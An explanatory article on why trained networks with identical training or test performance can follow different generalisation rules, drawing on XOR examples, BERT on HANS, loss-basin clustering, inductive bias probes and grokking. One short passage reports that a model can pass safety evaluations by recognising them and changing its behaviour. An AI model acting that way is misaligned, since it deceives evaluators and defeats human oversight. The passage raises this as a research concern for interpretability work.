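# Which generalisation strategy a neural network has learned, and why its weights do not readily tell us

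## What it means to ask which algorithm a network has learned

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers through many small arithmetic steps. Image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Engineers choose a general form for the function, collect examples of the outputs they want, and run a procedure that adjusts the function until it reproduces the examples, so they do not program the steps themselves. Usually many different functions would reproduce the examples equally well, and the procedure produces one of them without any description of which one it is.

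A finished network's generalisation strategy is the rule it follows on inputs that were not among its training examples. Its learned algorithm is the series of intermediate steps it takes from an input to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of networks, deals with both, and they are easy to confuse. A network small enough to work out on paper shows why the two need to be identified separately.

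### Weights, activations and training

Networks consist of units. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed simple function. The result is the unit's activation. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, recommends the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the default choice for this function. ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

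A neural network's weights (a term that usually includes the biases) stay fixed after training, while its activations change with every input. Large language models can have billions or trillions of weights, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), and researchers don't know how to choose good values for them in advance, so they start with random values and train the model.

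Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. A common loss is the mean squared error: take the gap between output and target on each example, square it, and average. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight w it works out the rate at which the loss L would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight the other way:

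w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the length of the step. Training repeats this step many times, updating all the weights at once. A language model's task is to predict the next word of a text, and each step makes the correct word slightly more likely.

The designer picks the form of the network, the data, the loss and the learning rate, but does not choose the computation that results. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The textbook chapter makes the narrower point that the training examples specify what the output should be at each training point, but not what the hidden layers should do.

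Chance also affects the result of training, because where gradient descent ends up depends on where it started. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed can produce a different network from the same procedure and data.

### Two networks for one small task

Exclusive or, written XOR, is a function of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its value is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has only four possible input pairs, so the training data can include all of them.

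Suppose a network with two hidden units is learning XOR and has reached the form ReLU(x+y) − v·ReLU(x+y−1), where only the weight v remains to be found and it starts at 1. Three of the four outputs are already right. At (1,1) the output is 2 − v = 1 where it should be 0, so the mean squared error is (2−v)²/4 = 0.25. The derivative of the loss with respect to v is −(2−v)/2 = −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step of gradient descent moves v from 1 to 1.25, and the loss falls to about 0.14. Further steps move v towards 2, where the loss is zero. Real training adjusts all nine of the network's weights and biases together, but it updates each one in the same way.

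With v = 2 this is the network that *Deep Feedforward Networks* presents as its worked solution. Call it the sum network:

ReLU(x+y) − 2·ReLU(x+y−1)

A second network of the same size, the difference network, also solves the task:

ReLU(x−y) + ReLU(y−x)

The table gives every activation in both, on the four training inputs and on one more.

| Input (x, y) | Target | ReLU(x+y) | ReLU(x+y−1) | Sum network's output | ReLU(x−y) | ReLU(y−x) | Difference network's output |
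|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | none | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks have a loss of exactly zero on the training data, so gradient descent has no error left to correct in either. But they compute their outputs differently. The sum network adds its inputs, then subtracts a penalty if the total exceeds 1. The difference network calculates how much x exceeds y and how much y exceeds x, then adds the two results.

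At (0.5, 0.5), the sum network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. XOR is undefined there, so neither output is wrong. The input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data, which contained only zeros and ones. (An in-distribution input comes from the same source.) A designer may well have a preference about such inputs, but the four training examples contain no information about it.

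Even infinitely many tests can fail to tell these two networks apart. The difference network computes |x−y| everywhere, and the sum network computes 1 − |x+y−1| inside the square whose corners are the four training inputs. Within that square, their outputs differ by twice the distance from the point to the nearest edge, so the gap is largest at the centre and zero on the edges. Someone could therefore hold one input at 0 or 1, vary the other continuously from 0 to 1, and never find a disagreement.

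A network of this shape can also compute XOR in other ways. Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, counted the possibilities when units output only 0 or 1. Each of the three units (two hidden, one output) can then compute 14 of the 16 logical functions of two inputs, which makes 14³ = 2,744 combinations. Sixteen of them compute XOR, or eight if one disregards the order of the hidden units. These include a logical counterpart of the sum network, "x or y, but not both", and one of the difference network, "x without y, or y without x". Bland illustrates another, in which one hidden unit checks that at least one input is 1, the other checks that not both are, and the output unit requires both checks to succeed. However, *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that gradient descent would usually not find clean, whole-number solutions to XOR like its own.

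### Outputs, rule and steps

So there are three things to keep apart: the outputs on the training data, the rule on other inputs, and the internal steps. The sum and difference networks share the first and differ in the other two. It is also possible to share the rule and differ only in the steps. Take a network with three hidden units:

ReLU(y) − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x−y)

For non-negative inputs, this gives |x−y|, as the difference network does. At (3, 1), for example, it computes 1 − 3 + 4 = 2. But it gets this result by taking the signed difference y − x and then correcting it whenever x is larger. No test on non-negative inputs could distinguish the two networks by their outputs.

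A complete account of the steps determines the rule, because anyone can carry out the steps on a new input and see what comes out, but the rule does not determine the steps.

An account of the steps can be right on the training data and wrong elsewhere. For example, on the four training inputs, the unit ReLU(x+y−1) in the table outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so "this unit computes AND" is accurate for those inputs. But the unit actually measures how far the sum exceeds 1, so at (0.8, 0.7) it outputs 0.5, which the AND description doesn't account for.

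Changing the internals of networks whose outputs agree can tell them apart. The simplest such change is ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network to see how the output changes. Setting ReLU(x+y−1) to zero in the sum network changes the output at (1,1) from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three answers intact. In the difference network, removing a hidden unit cannot change the answer at (1,1), because both hidden units are already zero there. Removing ReLU(y−x) makes the answer at (0,1) wrong instead, so ablation distinguishes the two networks using only the training inputs.

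The results of ablation, or switching off part of a network, are harder to interpret in larger networks. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found models in which many independent clusters of components do exactly the same thing. After switching off a part, they have also seen the remaining components take over its function. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that the part was doing nothing.

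### Marr's levels

The distinction between what a system computes and how it does so is older than today's neural networks. David Marr, a computational neuroscientist, gave it its best-known form in 1982, when he proposed three levels for analysing any information-processing system. (An earlier version, by Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four.) The computational level covers the problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns inputs into outputs. The implementational level covers how the system is physically realised.

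Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, it does addition, which is the right operation partly because the total should not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items. At the algorithmic level, it might work on decimal digits and carry from one column to the next. At the implementational level, it uses gears or transistors.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) place a neural network's multiplications by its weights, and the hardware that performs them, at the implementational level. They argue that people know essentially everything there is to know formally at this level. The learned algorithm belongs to the algorithmic level. The generalisation strategy fits best in the part of the computational level that concerns what function the system computes.

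The fit is imperfect because Marr's computational level also includes the reason for the function. For a trained network, the obvious candidate is the training objective. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend starting there because people wrote the objective themselves. The objective can help predict a network's behaviour. A language model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness ought to be irrelevant. Ku and colleagues cite experiments in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, so it was not simply counting. It presumably did better on 30 because that number is more frequent in ordinary writing.

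But the result does not show which internal steps produced the errors. The objective alone is also not enough to describe a network at the computational level, because the sum network and the difference network satisfy the same objective perfectly but compute different functions.

### Why reading the weights and running the network do not settle it

Anyone with a network's weights can read each one exactly and run the network on any input to see what it does, so finding out which algorithm it has learned may look easy. Biologists have no comparable access to a brain.

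Running the network shows its output for only one input at a time. To say which algorithm it has learned, we need a description that also covers the inputs nobody has tried, which are nearly all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of twenty pieces each. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a full record of the arithmetic on one input is an explanation of a sort, and even a formal proof that this input leads to this output. But it is neither concise nor illuminating, and it covers only that input.

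Reading the weights worked for the XOR networks because their formulas fit on one line, and a little algebra turned them into rules for the whole square. This method does not scale. Once we know which ReLU units are active, meaning above zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, so in principle we could write out the complete rule by working through every pattern of active and inactive units. Two units allow at most four patterns, but a thousand units with as many inputs can allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than three hundred digits. Nobody could use a list that long, even if a computer could produce it. The weights are also a poor label for the algorithm because different sets of weights can carry out the same one. For example, swapping the two hidden units of the sum network reorders its weights without changing the algorithm.

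*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard for explanations. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate stages match as well. For the three-unit network above, the explanation "it computes ReLU(x−y) and ReLU(y−x) and adds them" is behaviourally faithful on all non-negative inputs but not explanatorily faithful.

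Which standard to apply depends on the purpose. Knowing the rule is enough to predict a network's outputs, if there is reason to believe the rule holds beyond the inputs already tested. Repairing one part of the network without damaging the rest requires knowing the steps. Evidence for either usually comes from a limited set of inputs, and several incompatible explanations of even a small trained network can pass the same test.

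The inputs that matter most for safety are often ones that no test included. Barez and colleagues note that a model can pass a safety evaluation because it has learned to recognise evaluations and adjust its behaviour to them, and that evaluators often cannot tell this from its outputs alone. Like the two XOR networks, such a model and a safe one would behave the same on every input that anyone checked but differently on later ones.

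## Models with the same test score can follow different rules

The sum network and the difference network have weights set by hand, for a task with only four inputs. Ordinary training on real data also produces networks that agree on familiar inputs and disagree on others. Researchers can show this by training the same model many times and comparing the copies' answers, without looking inside them.

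### Underspecification

Engineers usually judge a trained network by its score on a held-out test set, a set of examples chosen at random from the same source as the training data and not used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks with equally good held-out scores. The score then gives no reason to prefer one of these networks, and which one training produces depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

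A test score can fail to determine which rule a model has learned, just as a system with fewer equations than unknowns can fail to determine the unknowns. Suppose a model computes a·x₁ + b·x₂, and in every example from the training source x₁, x₂ and the target are the same number. Any a and b that add up to 1 fit both the training data and the held-out examples perfectly, because both come from that source. But at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the model with a = 1 and b = 0 outputs 1, while the model with a = 0 and b = 1 outputs 0.

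Networks can also fail outside the training data because a bad rule fits that data better than the right one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which appeared around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. A network that ignored the ink would probably have scored worse on held-out images, so we would expect every well-trained copy to have the same defect. When the problem is underspecification, a network with the right rule would have scored just as well, and the copies differ from one another.

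Stress tests, which are inputs designed to check for one particular behaviour, can distinguish a fault in the data from an underspecified training procedure. Researchers first train several copies of a network that differ only in an arbitrary choice such as the seed, and confirm that their held-out scores match. If the data are at fault, all the copies should do worse on the stress tests by about the same amount, whereas if the procedure is underspecified, their scores vary. D'Amour and colleagues tested systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and found evidence of underspecification in all four areas. They also conclude that pushing a network towards the right rule need not reduce held-out accuracy, since a network with that rule may already be among those that score equally well.

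### A hundred copies of BERT

Early evidence for this scatter came from artificial tasks. In one 2018 experiment, 50 copies of a network all scored above 99% on a held-out test of symbol replacement, but their scores on one out-of-distribution test ranged from close to 0% to over 90%. However, the experimenters had deliberately left certain kinds of example out of the training data, so it was unclear whether ordinary data would have the same effect.

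McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested this with BERT, a language model from Google. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the trained model, which means they trained each copy further on a specific task. The training runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the classifier, a small final layer that turns BERT's activations into an answer.

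The task was natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The training examples came from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs, and on 72% of the pairs the copies were either all right or all wrong.

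McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a diagnostic set, meaning a set of inputs for which a suspected shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. HANS targets three shortcuts, each of which leads a model to answer "entailment" because the two sentences match superficially. The table gives the copies' accuracy on pairs where the shortcut's answer is wrong. Guessing would score 50%, since HANS counts contradiction and neutral as one answer.

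| Shortcut | Example of a wrong inference | Lowest copy | Mean | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: all the hypothesis's words are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 3% | 13% | 24% |

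On pairs where the shortcuts give the right answer, every copy scored at least 93%. Scores varied most on lexical overlap. When the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object of the premise (from "The doctor visited the lawyer" to "The lawyer visited the doctor"), one copy got every pair wrong and another got 66% right.

This is strong evidence that the copies follow different rules, but weak evidence that any of them learned English grammar. Even 66% is modestly better than guessing, and no copy scored above 4% on passive sentences like the one in the table. A safer conclusion is that all the copies relied on word overlap, some much more than others.

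Ordinary test scores can be a poor guide to which copies of a model are better. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, fine-tuned BERT's base version 1,000 times on MRPC, a small set of sentence pairs. The 15% of runs that did best on one held-out set were only 0.09% better than average on a second, so most of the differences in score were due to luck with the particular test examples. This result depends on the model, because BERT's larger version showed real differences between runs. But even a real difference in held-out score would not show how a copy handles sentences like those in HANS.

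### Straight lines between trained models

The 100 copies might have been spread along a continuous range, or they might have formed separate groups. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for groups in the same 100 models by mixing their weights. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the complete lists of weights of two models, then for any α between 0 and 1 there is a mixed model with weights

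αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixed model moves in a straight line from the second model to the first. Two good models often have equally good models all along the line between them. If instead the loss rises in the middle, there is a barrier. With L for the loss, the barrier height is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a straight line drawn between the losses of the two end models:

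BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)) ]

This measure can miss a ridge. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 1.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0. The loss never exceeds the level of the two ends, so the barrier height is zero, but there are clearly two valleys with a ridge between them. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier height on any section of the line:

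CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over γ and β of BH(γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂, βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂)

where γ and β run from 0 to 1 and mark the ends of the section. In the example, the section from the second point to the fourth gives a gap of 0.2. A group of models with small gaps between them lies in one basin, a region of low loss without large ridges.

Two models that follow the same rule can still have a barrier between them. For example, swapping the two hidden units of the difference network for XOR gives an equivalent network. Halfway between the two networks, the weights into each hidden unit cancel and both units compute ReLU(0), so the output is always 0 and the mean squared error is 0.5. Juneja and colleagues checked for this by searching for a reordering of units that would align their models better. The search found none, though they note that it may have missed one.

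Juneja and colleagues measured the convexity gap between every pair of models using ordinary MNLI examples. Grouping the models by these gaps gave two clusters, one of 88 models and one of 12. The smaller cluster did much worse on the lexical overlap part of HANS, and they describe its models as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words. They describe the larger cluster as aware of syntax but inclined to the constituent shortcut. These labels are only approximate, because a model that strictly followed word overlap would also fail the constituent examples, where all the hypothesis's words are in the premise too, yet the smaller cluster tended to do better on them than the larger one. Juneja and colleagues conjecture that models avoid the constituent shortcut because they have failed to learn about constituents at all.

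They repeated the experiment on QQP, a set of Quora question pairs in which the task is to spot duplicates. The diagnostic set was PAWS-QQP, in which reordering words can change a question's meaning. The models again formed two clusters, and the smaller one did worse on the diagnostic set. The table gives each cluster's mean score. The score for the question pairs is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed duplicates and false alarms.

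| Test | Source | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Difference, in standard deviations of the larger cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | in-distribution | 84.4% | 83.9% | 2.5 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | out-of-distribution | 30.1% | 9.6% | 1.9 |
| QQP | in-distribution | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.0 |
| PAWS-QQP | out-of-distribution | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.4 |

An older idea is that a model generalises better if its loss is flat around its final weights than if it is sharp, meaning that a small change to the weights can raise the loss a lot. Sharpness predicted these models' performance on HANS poorly, and the basin a model was in predicted it much better. Training longer also did not seem to move models out of their basin. On QQP, models near the boundary between the clusters sometimes drifted into the larger one, but those well inside either cluster moved further into it.

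*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a later analysis of the same BERT models, describes the split by HANS score and the split by connectivity as essentially equivalent. That is a little too strong, because Juneja and colleagues found that models in the larger cluster behave more like those in the smaller cluster the closer they are to the boundary between the two.

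A more serious difficulty, which Juneja and colleagues raise themselves, is that the clusters also differ in-distribution, as the table shows. On QQP this difference is far clearer than the one on the diagnostic set. The smaller clusters may just contain slightly worse models. Juneja and colleagues answer this well for MNLI, where models that do well on the constituent examples tend to do worse on ordinary MNLI. That would be odd if the clusters differed only in overall quality. For QQP they concede that word order may be the wrong description of what separates the clusters. They also measured in-distribution performance on the same examples they used to form the clusters, so that comparison is not independent.

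RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer initial training, did better on lexical overlap and showed no clear clusters. Why a given run ends up in one basin or the other is a separate question about training.

### Averages that hide two kinds of model

If copies of a model fall into groups, their average score can be one that no copy has. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) show this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, using a task with two explicit candidate rules. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to turn English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

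One rule that produces this question moves the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule). Another moves the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule, which is correct for English). Every question in the training data fits both rules. They produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the linear rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On a test of such sentences, a model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

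Zhao and colleagues trained 80 copies in each setting. With six layers of units, most copies scored 100% and some scored 0%. With three layers, the copies' scores clustered around 70%, which means that they applied neither rule consistently. A set of six-layer copies in which 70% scored 100% and the rest scored 0% would also average 70%, so an engineer who saw only the averages could not tell the two cases apart.

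The same pattern, which statisticians call bimodal, appeared in arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues trained models from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, one group of models succeeded and another failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. A researcher who trains only one model per size, as is usual because of the cost, could therefore mistake a gradual rise in the odds of success for a sudden leap in ability.

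The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured loss, which varies continuously, so they are not just a result of accuracy counting each answer as right or wrong. In a related experiment with Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, they reset the last layers and retrained the model from 80 seeds on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With one mixture, copies of the smallest model split into a group near 0% accuracy, which had not learned to answer in the required format, and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The distribution of training loss across these copies had a single smooth peak, with no sign of the split.

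On some tasks, models divide less clearly into groups. BERT's scores on HANS, for example, varied widely, and clusters accounted for only part of the variation.

### How behavioural tests tell rules apart

HANS and the unicorn sentences distinguish between candidate rules, as the point (0.5, 0.5) did for the XOR networks, but they test a model only on the task it already performs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the inductive bias probe, which tests how a model learns new tasks. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit the data.

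Their reasoning is that a model that has grasped the structure behind its data should use it when it has to extrapolate from a few examples. Take the board game Othello, and a model trained to predict the next move from the list of moves so far. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues invented 100 small tasks by giving each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that the right answer depended only on the board. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each task with 100 examples, and looked at its answers on other move lists. If D is one such set of examples, m_D the model fine-tuned on it, and φ(x) the board that the move list x leads to, the two measures are:

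R-IB = probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB is high if the model responds the same way to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and D-IB is high if it responds differently to different boards. Both are needed because a model that gave the same answer to every input would get a perfect R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

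The transformer's preferred move was legal about 90% of the time, yet its R-IB was 0.70 and its D-IB 0.62. A transformer with no Othello training, given the same small tasks, scored 0.71 and 0.84. So training to predict moves had not taught the model to rely on the board. Further tests suggested that it relied instead on which moves were legal, which is all it needed to know to predict legal moves. The models gave more similar answers to two different boards if the same moves were legal on both.

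Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the squared distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not contain the distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

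Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the probe gives indirect evidence about the rule the original model followed. It measures what the model becomes after learning something new, which is useful to know when people will adapt the model to many tasks.

It also gives little evidence of which rule the model learned instead of the one being tested. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure in the orbit result to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model started with an unrelated random code for each bin. It therefore had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new models on continuous coordinates, added noise to make the models robust, and varied how many past positions a model could see.

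Models given 100 past positions encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Models given only two encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first kind fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve, as Kepler might have, while the second computes forces, as Newton would. Both rules predict ordinary orbits. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model can encode a quantity without using it and these are not the models that Vafa and colleagues tested. But a researcher testing only for Newton's law would have counted the ellipse-fitting model as a failure and missed that it had a coherent rule.

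Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe requires the tester to specify a structure in advance, and Liu and colleagues say the same of theirs. Diagnostic sets have the same limit. A third possible rule for the unicorn sentences is to move the first auxiliary that does not come directly after "who" or "that". This rule ignores sentence structure, yet it gives the correct question for both examples above. A tester who considered only the linear and hierarchical rules, and tried only sentences of those two forms, would wrongly conclude that a model using the third rule had learned the hierarchical one. "My unicorn who the dogs do see does move" would distinguish them, because the third rule moves "do" instead of "does", but only someone who had thought of the third rule would have a reason to try that sentence.

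Comparing many copies of a model partly avoids this problem. Juneja and colleagues formed their clusters from ordinary examples, so their method can reveal that copies differ before anyone has guessed how. To identify the difference, they still needed HANS and PAWS-QQP, which other researchers had built around suspected shortcuts.

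## What in training favours one rule over another

Engineers know almost everything about how a network was trained, including the data, the loss, the update formula and the seed. In principle they could repeat the run and get the same weights, but they would learn nothing new about the rule the network follows. It would be more useful to know which training conditions make one rule more likely than another when both fit the data.

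The model a·x₁ + b·x₂ from the previous section fits its training data perfectly whenever a + b = 1, and we can work out exactly which of these solutions gradient descent reaches. Since x₁ and x₂ are always equal in those data, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so a − b keeps its initial value. A run that starts at a = 0, b = 0 ends at a = 0.5, b = 0.5. A run that starts at a = 0.9, b = −0.3 ends at a = 1.1, b = −0.1. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 the two models output 0.5 and 1.1, only because they started from different weights.

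Weight decay, a training penalty that pulls weights towards zero, changes this. Suppose the penalty is (β/2)(a² + b²) with β = 0.01, the learning rate is 0.1, and every training input is 1. The error in a + b shrinks by about 40% per step, so 1% of it is left after nine steps. The difference a − b shrinks by 0.1% per step and takes about 690 steps to halve. The model therefore fits its training data almost at once, but its rule keeps drifting towards a = b long after the training loss has stopped falling noticeably.

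### Grokking and the cost of memorising

Larger networks can show a similar delay, which researchers call grokking. A network reaches perfect accuracy on its training data but does badly on held-out examples. Much later, with no change in the data, its held-out accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues discovered this in 2021. A standard example is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number such as 113. With 113, there are 113² = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trains on some of them.

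*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to competition between two circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that carries out a given task. One circuit memorises the training answers, and the other uses a general method, which for modular addition is trigonometric. Both contribute to the logits, the scores the network gives to the possible answers.

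A network that already answers correctly can still lower its loss by raising the logit of the right answer, but this usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The outcome depends on each circuit's efficiency, meaning how large a logit it produces for a given parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, training can reduce the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the other. If the general circuit also takes longer to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later.

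Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation where gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two fixed lookup tables. The simulation reproduced the delay. When they made the general table less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when they made both tables equally fast to learn, there was no delay.

The size of the data set should determine which circuit is cheaper. A general method already covers any new example, so it costs the same however many there are. A memorising circuit has to store each new answer. Let P_gen be the norm that the general circuit needs to reach a given logit, and P_mem(D) the norm that the memorising circuit needs to reach the same logit on D training examples. Weight decay of strength α adds α/2 times the squared norm to the loss, so the two circuits cost the same at the critical data size D_crit, where

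(α/2)·P_mem(D_crit)² = (α/2)·P_gen²

Memorising incurs a smaller weight-decay penalty than the general method below this critical size, and a larger one above it. The strength of weight decay, α, appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the critical size should not depend on α as long as it is above zero.

Varma and colleagues measured the parameter norm that memorising requires by training small transformers on random answers, which no general method can fit. To measure the same for the general circuit, they used networks that had trained on large data sets and whose logits came almost entirely from the trigonometric method. At a fixed logit, the norm rose with data set size for the memorising networks and stayed flat for the general ones. But the norm varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than the general ones.

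The theory also implies that a network can go back to memorising. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the questions until they were fully accurate, then continued training on only a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other questions fell sharply to near zero. They called this ungrokking. The drop came at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay, as the cancelled α implies. This is good evidence for the theory, because the researchers only removed examples and added no new or conflicting ones.

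Evidence from near the critical size is weaker. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six reached middling accuracy after a delay, as the theory would predict if two circuits were evenly matched. But the theory is also consistent with one circuit dominating in every network.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) later supported the idea of a threshold. It studies networks with about 12,000 weights, measures a threshold in how much of the task the training data cover, and describes the critical data size as that threshold's mechanistic counterpart. But more data do not always help when training time is limited. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) cites experiments on parity (deciding whether a list contains an odd number of ones) in which networks generalised from smaller data sets but failed to learn from a larger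 one before training ended.

How quickly a network can learn each rule also matters. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) timed how long transformers of various sizes took to memorise random answers and how long they took to generalise on modular division. Small models generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set, because they were slower to memorise than to find the general solution. Larger models memorised faster, and grokking began at roughly the model size where the two times were equal, though with a consistent offset. Extrapolating from these times, Song and Ye predicted that no model size would consistently produce grokking when the modulus was a prime above about 168. At 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten seeds. They acknowledge that their measure of generalisation time is imperfect,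 since models may do some memorising during that time.

### Simple by which measure

Circuit efficiency is one form of simplicity bias, the broader idea that training tends to end at simple functions even when complicated ones fit the data equally well. Using this idea to predict which rule a network will learn requires a measure of simplicity, and reasonable measures rank rules differently.

Suppose that in the two-weight model's training data, x₂ is always twice x₁ and the target equals x₁. Any weights with a + 2b = 1 fit this data. Two penalties that both favour small weights then lead to different rules. Weight decay, which penalises squared weights, leads to about a = 0.2, b = 0.4. A penalty on absolute values, |a| + |b|, leads to about a = 0, b = 0.5, so the model ignores x₁.

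Varma and colleagues' account compares rules by the weight norm they need and relies on weight decay, yet networks sometimes grok without weight decay. They acknowledge that this makes their account incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent has a similar bias. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), grokking without weight decay can happen in classification tasks, but probably not when a network predicts a quantity. The two-weight model fits that pattern, since it predicts a quantity and a − b never changes without weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model in which the delay before generalisation persists without weight decay, though the weight-decay penalty still determines whether the model can reach a chosen test score.

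Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, produced grokking on modular addition with other penalties, including the one on absolute values. In that experiment, the network generalised even though the ordinary norm rose after it had memorised its data, so generalisation does not require a falling norm. They also proved, under some assumptions about the loss, that the delay is proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength). The two-weight model shows why, because its difference a − b shrinks by exactly that product at each step.

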